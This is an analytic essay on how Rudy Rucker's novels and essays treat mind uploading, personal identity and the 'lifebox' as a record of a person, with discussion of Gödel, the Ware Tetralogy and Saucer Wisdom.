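# Mind uploading and software immortality in Rudy Rucker's fiction

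## Rudy Rucker and the idea of the mind as software

Mind uploading is the copying of the information in a person's brain so that a machine, or another body, can run it. Rudy Rucker, an American mathematician and novelist, has written fiction about it since 1979. He calls the result software immortality, in which a running copy of the mind carries on after the body dies. His view of what such a copy needs has changed. In the early novels, a person is a pattern that any suitable machine can run. From 1986 he also wrote about the lifebox, a store of someone's memories and words that other people can question. In his 2021 novel *Juicy Ghosts*, a stored mind is fully alive only when it has a living body to work through.

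Rucker was born in Louisville, Kentucky, in 1946 and earned a doctorate in mathematical logic at Rutgers University. He taught mathematics at a state college in Geneseo, New York, then spent 1978 to 1980 in Heidelberg on a German research grant, where he wrote the novel *Software* and worked on a popular book about infinity. *Software* won the first Philip K. Dick Award, an American prize for paperback science fiction. In 1986 he moved to California to teach computer science at San Jose State University. He learned the subject as he taught it and stayed until 2004. He is one of the founders of cyberpunk, the science fiction movement of the 1980s. In an essay from that decade, reprinted in his *Collected Essays* (2012), he defines cyberpunk as readable, information-dense fiction about "the new thought forms that are coming out of the computer revolution".

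Seven of his novels are relevant here. *Software* (1982), *Wetware* (1988), *Freeware* (1997) and *Realware* (2000) make up the Ware Tetralogy, which begins with a society of intelligent robots on the Moon. *Postsingular* (2007) has a sequel, *Hylozoic* (2009), named after the doctrine that every object is in some sense alive. The seventh novel is *Juicy Ghosts* (2021).

### Hardware, software and the copy in the next room

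A computer's hardware is its physical machinery, and its software is the programs and data that the machinery holds. The same software can run on many machines, and copying it leaves the original in place. In Rucker's *Software*, the old robot designer Cobb Anderson applies these terms to himself after waking up in a robot body. He reflects that the brain is hardware and that the information in it, including memories, habits, opinions and skills, is software.

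This is the pattern view of a person, which holds that you are who you are because of how your memories, habits and skills are organised, whatever material carries them. A computer scientist at IBM, writing for the website Edge, took this view to an extreme, suggesting that a mind could exist in patterns of twigs or in the flocking of birds. He added that a copy of your brain with the same structure in different materials "would think it was you".

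A copy of a person's mind would probably believe it was that person. Whether it would be right is the problem of personal identity. Suppose a machine scans a woman named Ann while she sleeps, without harming her, and builds a perfect duplicate of her in the next room. In the morning two women wake up, both remember Ann's childhood, and both answer to her name. They are exactly alike when they wake, but they are two people. If someone pinches one, the other feels nothing, and by lunchtime they have had different experiences. So being exactly like Ann is not the same as being Ann, even though in ordinary life the only person exactly like Ann is Ann herself.

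If the scan kills Ann, the duplicate is the same as before, except that nobody is left to dispute her claim to be Ann. It is hard to see how a death in one room could turn the woman in the other room into Ann. Someone who hopes to survive by uploading can answer that strict identity is the wrong thing to care about, and that it is enough if somebody with Ann's memories and character goes on living. A critic will reply that Ann wanted to wake up herself, and that this takes continuity, an unbroken link between earlier and later stages of one person.

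How much reason there is to doubt that an upload is the original person depends on the method. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) distinguishes replacing the brain part by part over time from scanning it and loading the result into a computer. Gradual replacement never produces two versions of a person, and there is no obvious moment when the original stops existing. Scanning can produce any number of copies. Cobb is scanned in *Software*, but Rucker's nonfiction argument in *Infinity and the Mind* (1982) begins with replacement. He argues that someone who gets an artificial leg, kidney or heart is still the same person. That is true, but a reader can accept it and still doubt that the Cobb who wakes after the scan is the original.

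### The conversations with Gödel

Rucker traces his idea to Kurt Gödel, the logician who proved that no consistent set of axioms and rules that we can write down will settle every question about the whole numbers. They met because Rucker, then a graduate student, had a photocopy of an unpublished Gödel manuscript. He puzzled over it for months, gave a talk on it and wrote to Gödel with questions. Gödel almost never answered letters, but he knew that Rucker came to a weekly seminar at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and one day he telephoned the seminar room and asked for him. Rucker's *Memories of Kurt Gödel* (1982) describes three visits in 1972 and a last telephone call in March 1977.

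Most of what Rucker reports from his visits to Gödel concerns set theory, time and the reality of mathematical objects. One exchange is closer to the subject of his later novels. Gödel thought it possible in principle to predict everything a person will do from heredity and environment. Rucker objected that he could learn the theory and then do the opposite. Gödel replied that the theory therefore exists but that no mischievous person will ever learn of it. If Gödel was right, a person's conduct follows from some description, and that description can be copied. Nothing in Rucker's account suggests that either man drew this conclusion at the time.

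By 1977 Rucker was working on whether machines can think. He imagined a machine that mimics all of a person's behaviour, both internal and external. A person, he argued, consists of hardware (the body and brain) and software (habits, knowledge and self-image). The machine has its own hardware and, by assumption, equivalent software, so it needs only to exist to be alive. Rucker concluded that consciousness is "nothing more than simple existence".

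Rucker's argument depends mostly on his list. Anyone who thinks that felt experience is something beyond behaviour and its inner workings will say that he left out the one item in dispute. He offers a reply of sorts by conceding that there is something further and holding that everything has it.

Rucker approached the point with Gödel indirectly, asking whether there was a single Mind behind all the appearances and activities of the world. Gödel said yes, and that the Mind is the thing that has structure but exists independently of its individual properties. Rucker then asked whether the Mind was everywhere or only in people's brains. Gödel answered, "Of course. This is the basic mystic teaching."

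In Rucker's account, Gödel agreed that Mind is everywhere but did not say that a machine could duplicate a person, and Rucker does not report asking him. The account is Rucker's alone, and he published it four years after Gödel's death. His notes, which he scanned and put online with *Conversations with Kurt Gödel* (2012), give it some support. In the notes on their last call, Rucker offers the choice of which shoe to put on first as an example of free will, and Gödel seems to reply, "But why wear shoes?" The notes are mostly handwritten, and Rucker admits they are hard to decipher in spots.

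### Robots that nobody could design

Rucker builds a chapter section around a published remark by Gödel about machine minds. Gödel wrote that people can never turn all of their mathematical insight into a mechanical system, but that a machine equal to that insight might exist, and people might even come across it without being able to prove what it was.

The reasoning rests on Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. It applies to any system of axioms and rules that a machine could apply, provided the system has a finite description, never contradicts itself and is strong enough for the basic facts of arithmetic. Such a system cannot prove its own consistency, which is the statement that it never proves a contradiction. Suppose a machine R has mathematical powers exactly equal to ours. R meets the three conditions, so it cannot prove its own consistency, and since we are its equals, we cannot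 prove R's consistency either. But Gödel held that we can see that our own mathematical intuition is free of contradiction. If we could read R's program and recognise it as a description of that intuition, we would immediately have established R's consistency. We could therefore never understand the program well enough to recognise it, and so we could hardly have written it.

Rucker gets round this with evolution. He imagines thousands of programs competing in a laboratory to be copied, perhaps on test scores, with random changes in each copy. Once the programs have grown too intricate to follow, their owners load them into robots that can build factories and more robots, and ship them to the Moon, which has plenty of cold, sunlight and silicon. There the robots compete for materials. Each is under orders never to copy itself exactly, and cosmic ray counts might determine the changes. Pairs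 of robots can also shuffle their programs together, as parents do with genes. Eventually one of their descendants might be R.

This is also the setting of *Software*. In an interview from about 1999, included in his *All the Interviews* (2019), Rucker names two main ideas in the novel. One is that self-reproducing robots on the Moon could evolve to become as intelligent as people, which he remembers as "a fairly radical notion" in 1979. The other is that such robots might be able to extract the software of a human personality and copy it onto a robot body. The chapter on Gödel helps to explain why he combined these ideas. In it, an old robot passes its program to a new one without understanding a line of it. If a program can be copied without being understood, then the fact that nobody understands the human mind does not by itself make copying one impossible, though there may be plenty of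 practical obstacles.

Rucker later found a mistake in the technical part of the argument and corrected it in a preface dated 2005. He had held that the code number of any humanlike program would be too complicated for a person to name. In fact, a person might be able to name one with a short recipe, such as seeding a random-number generator with 1946, creating a million random programs, and breeding them for a billion generations against fixed tests on certain books, films and games. The result might be a neural network with 100 trillion numerical settings, too many for anyone to comprehend, but its name would fit in a paragraph. Even with this correction, we could not prove that the machine was sane, just as we cannot prove it of a person. Rucker remarks that you can share a house with someone for fifteen years and grow confident of their sanity, and then one day they start saying things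 that are completely insane.

Rucker has given conflicting accounts of when he came to believe all this. In *Can Robots See God?*, Rucker (2008) says that in the 1970s he hoped to perfect an argument that no program can fully emulate a human mind, and that he changed his mind over three decades as a working computer scientist. In a 2024 essay, he says he developed his ideas about software minds in the early 1970s, in discussion with Gödel. His published reports of his 1972 visits to Gödel don't mention robot minds, but in his 1982 book he already accepts robots that think as people do. He therefore most likely changed his mind around 1977, later than he says in the 2024 essay and much earlier than he remembered in 2008.

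### "I am"

In the novel, Cobb divides a person into two parts, but Rucker, writing as himself, names three: hardware, software, and consciousness, by which he means the sense of self, the spark of life or even the soul. He argues that one can replace anything in the hardware or software without affecting the consciousness, because there is nothing individual about consciousness. He reprinted an abridged version of the argument in *Skrbina's “Panpsychism in the West.” Rudy's “Panpsychic Manifesto.” Robot Consciousness* (2018).

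Rucker says that if you take away everything about a person that could change, what remains is the bare feeling expressed by the words "I am". Everyone would have to express that feeling in the same words, so perhaps there is only one consciousness, and individual people are aspects of it. And if the essence of consciousness is simply to exist, then everything that exists is conscious, including rocks, sheets of paper, and robots whose behaviour hasn't yet reached our level. Rucker prefers to say "Machines can be as good as people!" rather than make the more usual claim that people are no better than machines.

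Rucker thus combines a mechanical claim with a mystical one. The mechanical claim is that a person's memories, habits and skills form a pattern that a machine can carry. The mystical claim is that everything that exists is conscious, so consciousness does not have to be transferred. If Rucker is right, the common fear that an uploaded copy would act like the person without being conscious is unfounded.

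Rucker's argument from "I am" doesn't settle which of the two women is Ann. Both exist and can say "I am", so both are conscious, but this doesn't distinguish Ann from the other woman. Rucker writes that only this one thought "ties me to the person I was twenty years ago". By his own account, though, the thought is the same in everybody, so it ties him just as closely to his neighbour. A mystic may be content with that, since if all minds are one, nobody is lost when a body dies. But then nobody needs a copy either. A copy would save the software, the part that makes Rucker different from his neighbour, and the argument doesn't establish whether a second instance of that software is the same person.

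In the 2005 preface, Rucker calls his treatment of the "I am" feeling somewhat disingenuous. He had come to think it more realistic to trace core consciousness to certain activities in the brain. Here he followed the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who held that core consciousness lies in continually representing how one's own body and sensations interact with the things around one. Rucker added that a program could model those activities too. His revision therefore leaves the mechanical claim intact, but it makes consciousness something that a system has to do. He has not kept to this view, though. The 2018 reprint retains the passage on bare existence without the correction, alongside a new manifesto which holds that every individual thing has a soul.

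### Was Rucker first?

Rucker thinks he has had too little credit for the idea. His claim to it grows stronger over the course of his 2024 essay, *Rudy Predicted Software Immortality*. Near the start, he says he was "one of the very first people to talk about software immortality". He then concedes that Wikipedia's entry on mind uploading in fiction lists some earlier science fiction, but says he was the first to write about the idea "in a semi-realistic way that matches our current technology". By the end, he says he "got there first". In an interview, *New AI * Writer Bots * What is Reality?*, Rucker (2026) said that before *Software* the idea was one that "nobody had worked out in detail", at least in science fiction.

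The bare idea of storing a whole mind is older than Rucker's fiction. In Frederik Pohl's story "The Tunnel Under the World" (1955), an advertising man copies the minds of a town's dead inhabitants into tiny robots and tests sales campaigns on them. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), a central computer stores citizens as patterns in its memory for ages at a time and periodically gives them new bodies. John Sladek's *The Müller-Fokker Effect* (1970), which a reader mentioned in the comments under Rucker's essay, is about a man whose personality ends up on computer tapes.

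The claim about a semi-realistic treatment is harder to judge, partly because Rucker chose the standard afterwards, but he can point to real differences. *Software* has an explicit theory, in the vocabulary of working programmers, of what the robots are copying. It also has a method for getting it out of the brain and a computer with a physical location. Cobb's mind runs on a supercooled machine in an ice-cream truck that follows his robot body around. Rucker also says that the word "software" was little known at the time, though philosophers had been comparing minds with computing machines for two decades. Hilary Putnam did so in "Minds and Machines" (1960), an essay Rucker cites for its reply to those who use Gödel's theorem against machine minds. Rucker can fairly claim to have been among the first novelists to take that comparison literally and work out how the copying would go.

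## The soul as software in the four Ware novels

*The Ware Tetralogy* (Rucker, 2010) collects the four novels in one volume. The first, *Software*, is set in 2020, when the government has handed Florida over to old people it can no longer afford to support. Cobb Anderson, once famous, is seventy, never quite sober, and expects his second-hand heart to fail within a year or two. The robots he built for the Moon evolved into boppers, intelligent machines that build their own successors. After they revolted in 2001, he was tried for treason.

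### Cobb's upload

A robot with Cobb's face finds him on the beach and offers to make him immortal, out of gratitude. It gives him $25,000 and talks about new organs and interferon, so he flies to the Moon expecting medical treatment. Sta-Hi Mooney, a young taxi driver who travels with him, works out that the boppers really want to cut up their brains and copy the contents. Cobb soon accepts this but goes ahead anyway, thinking of it as "committing suicide to keep from getting killed".

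An old bopper called Ralph Numbers explains the method to Cobb on the way. A holographic EEG maps the brain's electrical activity from outside the skull. Memories are harder to get because in the novel they are chemical, coded on strands of RNA, which the boppers have to extract and read with spectroscopes and X-rays. They also slice the brain thinly to see which neurons connect to which. The idea that RNA stores memories had a following in the 1960s but has not held up. Neuroscientists now map the wiring of small brains by slicing them in much the same way as the boppers. Cobb begins to ask whether a robot with his brain patterns would really be him, but a digging robot interrupts and he never finishes the question.

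Sta-Hi watches through a window as a machine takes Cobb apart and plants his organs in a tank. Cobb never feels himself lose consciousness. He becomes so confused that he can't tell left from right or yes from no, and then he is buying an ice cream in Florida. His robot double has spent the past week in his cottage with his neighbour Annie, and he has its memories of that week as well as his own. He mutters "I am" and then "I am me", because he again has something that was missing from the robot's memories.

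This scene is awkward for Rucker's view that everything that exists has the feeling behind those words. The robot existed all week and behaved enough like Cobb to fool Annie, yet the feeling arrives only with Cobb's software. One could reply that the robot had the bare feeling but no program for noticing it. But then what Cobb regains on waking is part of his software, and existence explains much less than Rucker wanted.

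That afternoon Cobb drinks two bottles of sherry. They have no effect, and a door in his chest opens to let the sherry out. Inside the door is a letter from the big boppers, the largest and most ambitious of the machines. They welcome him to his new hardware and mention that a remote, supercooled processor does part of his thinking. He realises that the processor must be in the ice-cream truck he keeps seeing, which houses a big bopper called Mr. Frostee.

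### The case for the pattern

Before any of this happens to Cobb, Sta-Hi hears the theory from Misty, a stewardess he meets in a hotel bar on the Moon. A gang in Florida killed a young woman named Misty Nivlac, and a robot among them recorded her brain. The spaceship BEX, itself a big bopper, now runs the recording and uses it to operate a robot body. "The soul is the software, you know," she tells Sta-Hi, explaining that habits and memories are what count and that the brain and body are just meat. As evidence, she says her free will came with the recording, so she can go on talking even though BEX keeps ordering her to be quiet.

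When Sta-Hi calls Misty just a robot the next morning, she asks whether he would say that about a woman with an artificial leg or a glass eye. She says she just happens to be artificial all over. Rucker makes the same argument in his own voice about legs, kidneys and hearts. Sta-Hi answers that she is a puppet as long as BEX has the final word, and Rucker partly supports him. When Misty learns who Cobb is, the narrator calls her "the bopper brain in the nose of the spaceship" and reports that it took certain steps. But Sta-Hi's objection is about who controls her. It would no longer apply if she had a machine of her own, and it doesn't settle whether a copy can be the person.

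Cobb gives the best version of the pattern view while driving Mr. Frostee's truck. He reflects that his two hands share a single "fiveness", and that in the same way the "Cobbness" once found in a man is now found, unchanged, on Mr. Frostee's chips. He sees the self as one more idea in the software, and he feels as much like himself as ever. Later he challenges Sta-Hi, "If I'm not Cobb Anderson, then who would I be?"

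It is a good question, because he has no other past to claim. But he could be someone new, who came into existence a few weeks ago with Cobb's memories. The comparison with hands also works against him. Both hands have five fingers, but they are two hands, and a man who loses one has lost something. Cobb half concedes this when he wonders whether the boppers are running another copy of him on the Moon, and then reflects that his own existence, "here and now", depends on keeping Mr. Frostee cold. If he were simply the pattern, a copy on the Moon would be enough for him to go on existing.

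Rucker never has the original Cobb argue with a copy of his mind. The double on the beach tells him "I'm you", and Cobb envies how healthy it looks, but at that point it has only a simple program and no recording of his mind. By the time the recording exists, the boppers have destroyed his brain.

Copying can also go wrong. The boppers recorded a welder called Phil and put the recording in charge of a repair robot, and his personality became that of "an affectless killer". Nobody in the novel tries to find out whether that one recording was faulty or recordings in general leave something out.

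### Living in the new body

After Cobb reads the letter in his chest, he understands that everything has gone according to plan, and he is furious. "Immortality, my ass," he says, and kicks his foot through the bathroom door. He is bothered most by feeling as if he is all here while his brain is somewhere else.

The letter includes a password to a library of subroutines, among them DRUNKENNESS and SEX. With DRUNKENNESS running, each breath through the left nostril makes Cobb one step drunker, and each breath through the right sobers him up. If he tries to go past about ten drinks, the program returns him to where he started. He activates SEX by speaking aloud, which confuses Annie. At a dance that evening he enjoys himself but is also ashamed of no longer being human, and he wonders, "Had he proved that the soul is real... or that it isn't?"

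The subroutines complicate the division between hardware and software, but they don't prove that Cobb has failed to survive, any more than a pacemaker would. His wish to get drunk was in the software, but drunkenness depended on the chemistry of a body that the boppers took apart. In *Wetware*, Rucker adds that the boppers would ideally have recorded the patterns in Cobb's muscles and glands as well, but only had time for his brain.

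Lee's *Evolution and Escapism*, an essay for a 1998 course on cyberspace and critical theory, argues that Cobb is angry because he no longer identifies with his body. His mind and his old body worked together, but in the new one he has to consult an inner computer even to become aroused. Lee also notes that Misty smiles "uncertainly" after her speech about the soul, and suspects that software may miss the blurred, unsystematic parts of a mind, but thinks Rucker takes no side.

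Lee is right about the anger, but it doesn't last. Within hours Cobb is congratulating himself on being immortal, and the next day he tells Mr. Frostee that he loves his new body. By then he has a mechanic's face, and he finds he can chat at a filling station as easily as he once did in research laboratories. His old body was hardly harmonious, since its heart was failing and he drank to avoid thinking about death.

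Weidenbaum (2026), in *OMAC YOUR ENTHUSIASM (14)*, thinks that embodiment is the novel's real subject and that the "soft" in the title matters more than the "ware". His examples include Cobb admiring his healthy double and Sta-Hi in bed with Misty, unable to forget the wires behind her eyes. This reading fits the scenes better than the speeches. Characters keep declaring that the body is only meat, but then a new face or a strong pair of arms changes how they live. Cobb is on his third body by the end of the book, so he is evidence only that a mind needs some body, not that it needs the one it was born with.

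Whoever runs a copied mind also has power over it. The big boppers have recorded a couple of hundred people and given robot bodies to only a few of them. Mr. Frostee wants everyone to give up flesh so that all minds can merge into one that spans the world. On the Moon, smaller boppers are already fighting a war to avoid being absorbed. Cobb dismisses attachment to one's individuality as "cultural conditioning". Mr. Frostee, a machine that collects brains, holds a view close to Rucker's own belief in a single consciousness.

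### "That's why death is impossible"

Mr. Frostee assures Cobb that he can't edit Cobb's will, because a human mind is "all of a piece" and picking it apart would leave only reflexes. But Mr. Frostee can still take away Cobb's body, and he gives Cobb a new one when it suits them both. When Sta-Hi's father, a spaceport security officer, threatens to dismantle Cobb, Cobb blows himself up, killing him, and wakes in another robot. Cobb then founds a cult called Personetics to persuade people to volunteer for brain recording.

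Sta-Hi tracks him down there and tells him that Cobb Anderson is dead and that no program can contain a soul. Cobb replies that the soul doesn't have to go into the program, because consciousness is existence itself and is everywhere. He now places existence alongside hardware and software, much as Rucker does, and concludes that existing on chips is the same as existing in flesh. He adds, "Potential existence is as good as actual existence." He reasons that a person's software is a set of mathematical relations, which nothing can destroy, so Sta-Hi's father still exists as an abstract possibility and death is impossible.

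The conclusion doesn't follow from the formula that a person is hardware plus software plus existence, because a man who has been blown to pieces lacks the hardware. Cobb avoids this problem only by treating possible existence as equal to actual existence. He gives no reason for doing so, and if the two were equal, hardware would never have been needed.

If mathematical patterns exist, as Gödel believed, then the pattern of Sta-Hi's dead father's mind exists in the way the number five does, and it never changes. Experience seems to require change, so a pattern that no brain or machine is running would have no experiences unless existence alone supplies them. Cobb believes it does, as Rucker did in 1982. But existence alone could supply only the bare "I am", which a sheet of paper would also have, while Sta-Hi misses a particular man who painted spaceships. And if consciousness is something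 that a brain or program does, as Rucker later held, a pattern that isn't running isn't conscious at all.

Sta-Hi's father lost the years to come, and the pattern would not give him those even if, as a defender could say, it includes his whole life in order and all of that life exists timelessly. Some philosophers do think of time this way. Cobb's premise also proves too much, since it would give existence to everyone who might have been born and to every possible version of Sta-Hi's father, including some in endless pain. It would also make the boppers' surgery pointless, since something indestructible does not need rescuing.

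Cobb doesn't live as if he believed his own argument that the soul is software. He worries about fuel, the police and the refrigeration unit, and compares himself to a snail with a ten-ton shell. While he is talking to Sta-Hi, Mr. Frostee learns that Sta-Hi once blew up a big bopper, takes control of the robot body from Cobb in mid-sentence and reaches for a knife. Sta-Hi escapes to his taxi and rams the truck. The truck's insulation splits, and Cobb, now seeing through its cameras, learns that one more degree of warming will destroy the circuits. He asks whether there is a copy of him on the Moon. "I don't know," Mr. Frostee answers. "What's the difference?" By Cobb's own argument there is none, but he still wants to know. The police who find the wreck poke through the remains with their clubs and talk of opening an electronics shop.

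### Cobb's second return

In *Wetware*, Rucker explains that the boppers kept a master recording of Cobb in a storage crystal and added his experiences on Earth as they occurred, right up to the crash. The crystal sits on a shelf for ten years. In 2030 a bopper named Berenice, who needs him for a diplomatic mission, loads the recording into another robot body. The new body has its own processor and can stand the heat of Earth, so he no longer needs a truck.

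Cobb's first feeling is "Again?" He tells the boppers that he has been in heaven, and tries to describe it before the memory fades: endless bright patterns, like clouds from an aeroplane, with a sun above them. This seems to support his old sermon, since he reports having been somewhere while nothing was running his pattern. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that he is his software, because nobody was adding anything to the crystal while it sat on the shelf. The novel allows two readings. Either his memories of heaven came from outside the recording, in which case there is more to him than software, or his mind made them up as it started, the way a sleeper can dream a long story to explain the alarm clock.

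His theory has also changed. He now calls the recording an idealised digital model, and says that it captures a soul only when it runs on a real body, whose matter is endlessly detailed and never quite exact. "We're not just form, is the point, we're content, too." He still considers flesh and chips equal, but because both are real matter rather than because both carry the same pattern, as he held in *Software*. He hasn't entirely abandoned the old view, since he also insists that part of him is still in heaven and always will be.

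Cobb has also lost his fear of death, which drove nearly everything he did in the first novel, and he thinks hundreds of times faster than before. Anyone who holds the pattern view has to decide how far a pattern can change before it belongs to someone else, but Cobb doesn't raise the question.

A recorded mind may never be run again. When Cobb asks after Ralph Numbers, the bopper Loki supposes that he is one of the crystals on the shelves. Loki explains that it wouldn't be efficient to keep everybody running, and "you might say he's extinct". Humans later kill Cobb again. Near the end of the book, Sta-Hi, who now calls himself Stahn, finds the recordings of four boppers, including Berenice, in a ruined laboratory but can't be bothered to carry them out.

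### Wendy and the Happy Cloak

*Wetware* also reverses the process, putting machine minds into human bodies. Berenice encodes a store of her knowledge and a kind of bopper consciousness into the RNA of a human embryo. The child teaches himself to read within days of birth.

Wendy's case is stranger. Stahn, her husband, killed her some years before the story begins. The boppers grow clones of her in tanks, with adult bodies and blank minds, and Stahn tries to escape from their underground city with a clone who can't walk without help. He is wearing a Happy Cloak, a sheet of thinking plastic that pushes fine probes into the wearer's neck and shares his senses. The Cloak suggests that a spare one could drive the clone. Stahn lays it over her, and eventually she stands up and says hello in Wendy's voice.

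Stahn greets Wendy as his wife, but her mind is the Happy Cloak's own. She is fairly open about this in a television interview, explaining that her body is a clone of his dead wife's and that he is thrilled to be living with "the same wetware". Rucker (2005) is blunter in *Notes for FREEWARE*, his working notes for the third novel, where he writes that Wendy is in a sense not human at all, and that her "whole personality in fact lives in her Happy Cloak", with the human body as an accessory.

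Wendy is therefore the reverse of Cobb, who keeps his mind and changes bodies, because she has the old body and somebody else's mind. On the pattern view she isn't Wendy at all, and Stahn has married a stranger. Stahn is lonely and killed his wife, so he has obvious reasons to overlook this, and his happiness is poor evidence about who she is. It does suggest that a face and a voice can matter to the bereaved as much as memories do. The Happy Cloak's successor is the psidot in *Juicy Ghosts*, which links a living body to a stored mind.

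### Minds as signals

In *Software* a recorded mind can already travel by radio, and Cobb calls Mr. Frostee a "soul transmitter". Rucker's plans for *Freeware* extend this to minds from space, which arrive as signals. Moldies, the creatures that Happy Cloaks become after a mold infects them, decode the signals and end up hosting the newcomers. In one note, Wendy runs the decoding scheme by accident and an alien called Quuz gets loose in her. The boppers built Cobb a body, but a mind that arrives as a signal has to use whatever hardware it finds, which may already hold another mind.

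The notes also show where Cobb came from. Rucker's father, Embry Cobb Rucker, died in August 1994, while his son was writing the novel. "Really Cobb and Stahn were always Pop and me," Rucker writes. He considers bringing Cobb back with half his brain gone and full of hatred for Stahn, reflecting how difficult his father had been at the end. He also records what his brother told him about their father's behaviour: "Half his brain was gone, Rudy! It wasn't him!" His brother meant this as comfort, but he was also applying the pattern view to a living man. If memories and habits make the person, illness can take someone away before the body dies, and a recording made at the end would preserve only what was left. In a later note, Rucker instead imagines Cobb as a kind father who tells a young man that he is proud of him.

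Rucker also thought Stahn should mention two precautions against death. One was a plan to have his brain recorded in a crystal, as the boppers had done with Cobb. The other was a lifebox, which requires only talking about oneself, not surgery.

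## The lifebox: a person preserved as a record

Rucker's case for the lifebox, Stahn's other precaution, begins by doubting the boppers' method. In "Lifebox Immortality", a 2009 essay, Rucker points out that the brain holds its information in the shapes and connections of nerve cells, in shifting chemical balances and in fleeting electrical currents, not in digital form. He is not at all sure that any scanner, or any machine that slices up a brain after death, will ever capture that information.

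He therefore proposes "a much weaker form of copying a personality", which keeps the memories and the connections between them without copying the brain. A lifebox can hold the memories and opinions that someone thinks to mention, but it can hold habits and skills only as far as that person can describe them. Cobb counted those as software too, so even someone who accepts the pattern view should expect a lifebox to preserve only part of the pattern.

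### How a lifebox works

The owner of a lifebox starts by talking to software that prompts them for stories, picks out the topics and asks follow-up questions. As the interviews go on, the software pairs things the owner said earlier to make new questions. Occasionally it asks something almost random to loosen them up. The result is a database of linked facts and anecdotes. The owner makes some links deliberately, while the software infers others from the way the conversation moves and adds more by matching words.

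Later, perhaps after the owner's death, somebody else asks a question. The lifebox searches the database for the question's important words and answers with what it finds. Ideally it also remembers each visitor, so it doesn't tell anyone the same story twice.

Rucker cares most about the links between memories. He says memories branch and rejoin like a banyan tree, which a memoir writer has to flatten into a single line of words. In *Web Mind #3*, Rucker (2000) calls an author's collected works an attempt to model the author's mind, but without the links. In the 2009 essay, he says the links "constitute your sensibility", meaning your characteristic way of jumping from one thought to the next. If enough links survive, he thinks saving only the memories is, in a sense, "perhaps enough".

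Suppose a woman always ends up talking about her father when the conversation turns to money. A lifebox would record this connection, so a visitor who asked it about money would soon hear about her father. That is a real part of her that a photograph album would miss. But the database contains only connections she has already made, while her sensibility also includes what she would say about subjects she never discussed. Something else has to supply those new thoughts, and Rucker's ideas about what that could be have changed over the years.

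### Leckesh and Ned

Rucker thinks he first used the word "lifebox" in "Soft Death", a story in *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* for September 1986. In the story, Doug Leckesh has signed up with a company that promises him immortality. *Rudy Predicted Software Immortality* reprints a passage in which a technician hands Leckesh a device the size of a cigarette pack and tells him to give it his life story, which takes most people a couple of weeks. The device asks what machines he first remembers. He names the television and his mother's vacuum cleaner, which she always ran during the Saturday cartoons, covering the screen with red and green static. The lifebox says it will come back to the vacuum cleaner, then asks what he liked best about Bugs Bunny.

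Leckesh takes the lifebox everywhere. When his wife and friends complain that he is ignoring them, he takes it to a booth in a bar. He has never had such a good listener, and he hasn't had so much fun in years. The company is selling immortality, but what he enjoys is the attention. At this stage he is dictating an autobiography, so the lifebox depends on what he chooses to tell it. His wife could presumably add a good deal that he would leave out.

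*Saucer Wisdom* (1999) is a novel written as non-fiction about Frank Shook, whom aliens take on tours of the future. On one tour, Frank sees an advertisement for a lifebox with the slogan "Remember Me". He watches a white-haired man named Ned pace his back yard, talking to the lifebox in his shirt pocket.

The aliens skip forward past Ned's death. In the version in *Web Mind #3*, Frank is struck by how easy it is to fast-forward past anybody's death. He reflects, "We all die, no matter what", so he evidently doesn't think that Ned has escaped death.

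Ned's grandchildren, Billy and Sis, play with one of the lifebox copies he left behind. They call it Grandpa, but they mock it and aren't as polite to it as they are to grown-ups. Billy asks about Grandpa's first car, and the lifebox mentions his dates in its answer. Sis makes sure her mother can't hear, then asks whether he and his dates "did it" in the car. The lifebox calmly tells her she is a little too young for that and offers to say more about the car.

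The lifebox's answer is good, and Ned might well have given it. A search for matching words would not produce it, because the lifebox needs information about who is asking. Rucker allows for this in 2009, saying that a lifebox would gradually build rudimentary simulations of its listeners. But the children treat the lifebox as a toy that holds their grandfather's stories. Ned has left his family a talking keepsake, and nobody in the scene wonders which of the copies is Ned, a question that would matter if one of them were.

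Later in Frank's future, people of all ages use lifeboxes to introduce themselves, sending one another links to their "context" much as they might share a home page. Few people read much of anyone else's, but having it available makes conversation easier and helps software interpret what a speaker means. The owners are still alive, so this use of the lifebox is not a form of survival.

### Why it need not reason

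*The Lifebox, the Seashell, and the Soul* (Rucker, 2005) is a non-fiction book about the idea that everything is a computation. The lifebox in the title stands for a digital version of a person, and the soul stands for the idea that a person is something ethereal that no digital version captures. The seashell stands for the intricate patterns that simple rules can generate.

Rucker says in the book that a lifebox "doesn't pretend to be an intelligent program" and that nobody should expect it to reason about problems. It is a compact memory with a little extra software, and it only has to give a reasonably good impression of a conversation with its owner. Since the owner has already done the thinking, the software can do this by finding the right piece of it.

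In *Making a Lifebox*, Rucker (2016) adds that he usually answers questions this way himself, searching for vaguely related "thought-snippets" and sticking them together instead of thinking hard. If the answer seems beside the point, he says in the comments, "that's the nature of talking to a human being". This may be fair about small talk, but Rucker has also written a thesis in mathematical logic and some twenty novels, and he admits that his own lifebox won't write his next chapter.

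Rucker thinks a program could be alive in the full sense, but he doesn't say this of current lifeboxes. In a lecture on the book, Rucker (2005) argued that software is capable of consciousness and predicted that some program would achieve it within a century. In 2009, he wrote that he did not see any near-term lifebox as "a living copy of its creator", and that his own would be one more work of art, not so different from a shelf of his collected works. To animate a lifebox, programmers might evolve intelligent software inside a computer, which could take an exceedingly long time, or they might find a fairly simple model of how consciousness works. Lifeboxes could then serve as "culture mediums" in which conscious minds develop.

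In *Talk on Lifebox for Telepathy and Immortality*, Rucker (2019) says a humanlike construct would need hardware comparable to a brain, software that makes the hardware behave like a mind, a lifetime of data, and consciousness. Lifeboxes provide the data. Beside consciousness he writes "How?", then gives two answers, the old "I am" and Damasio's account of a brain that watches itself watching the world. The first answer implies that a lifebox is already conscious, as is a rock, while the second implies that it would need machinery a database lacks. Even if a conscious mind developed from Ned's memories, it might be a different person with detailed knowledge of Ned.

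### Borrowing another mind

An easier way to get new thoughts out of an old record is to have a living person think them. Rucker concedes that memories and links "aren't enough to generate an emulation of you", but he says someone who studies them closely can briefly get into your frame of mind, which he calls twinking. He argues that people can in principle carry out any computation and are very good at absorbing anecdotes, so your memories are a kind of software that runs on other human beings. He says he has twinked Gödel, Jack Kerouac and Joey Ramone, among others. In his view, great artists are immortal because their admirers twink them faithfully, and a lifebox would give the same chance to people who can't write a book.

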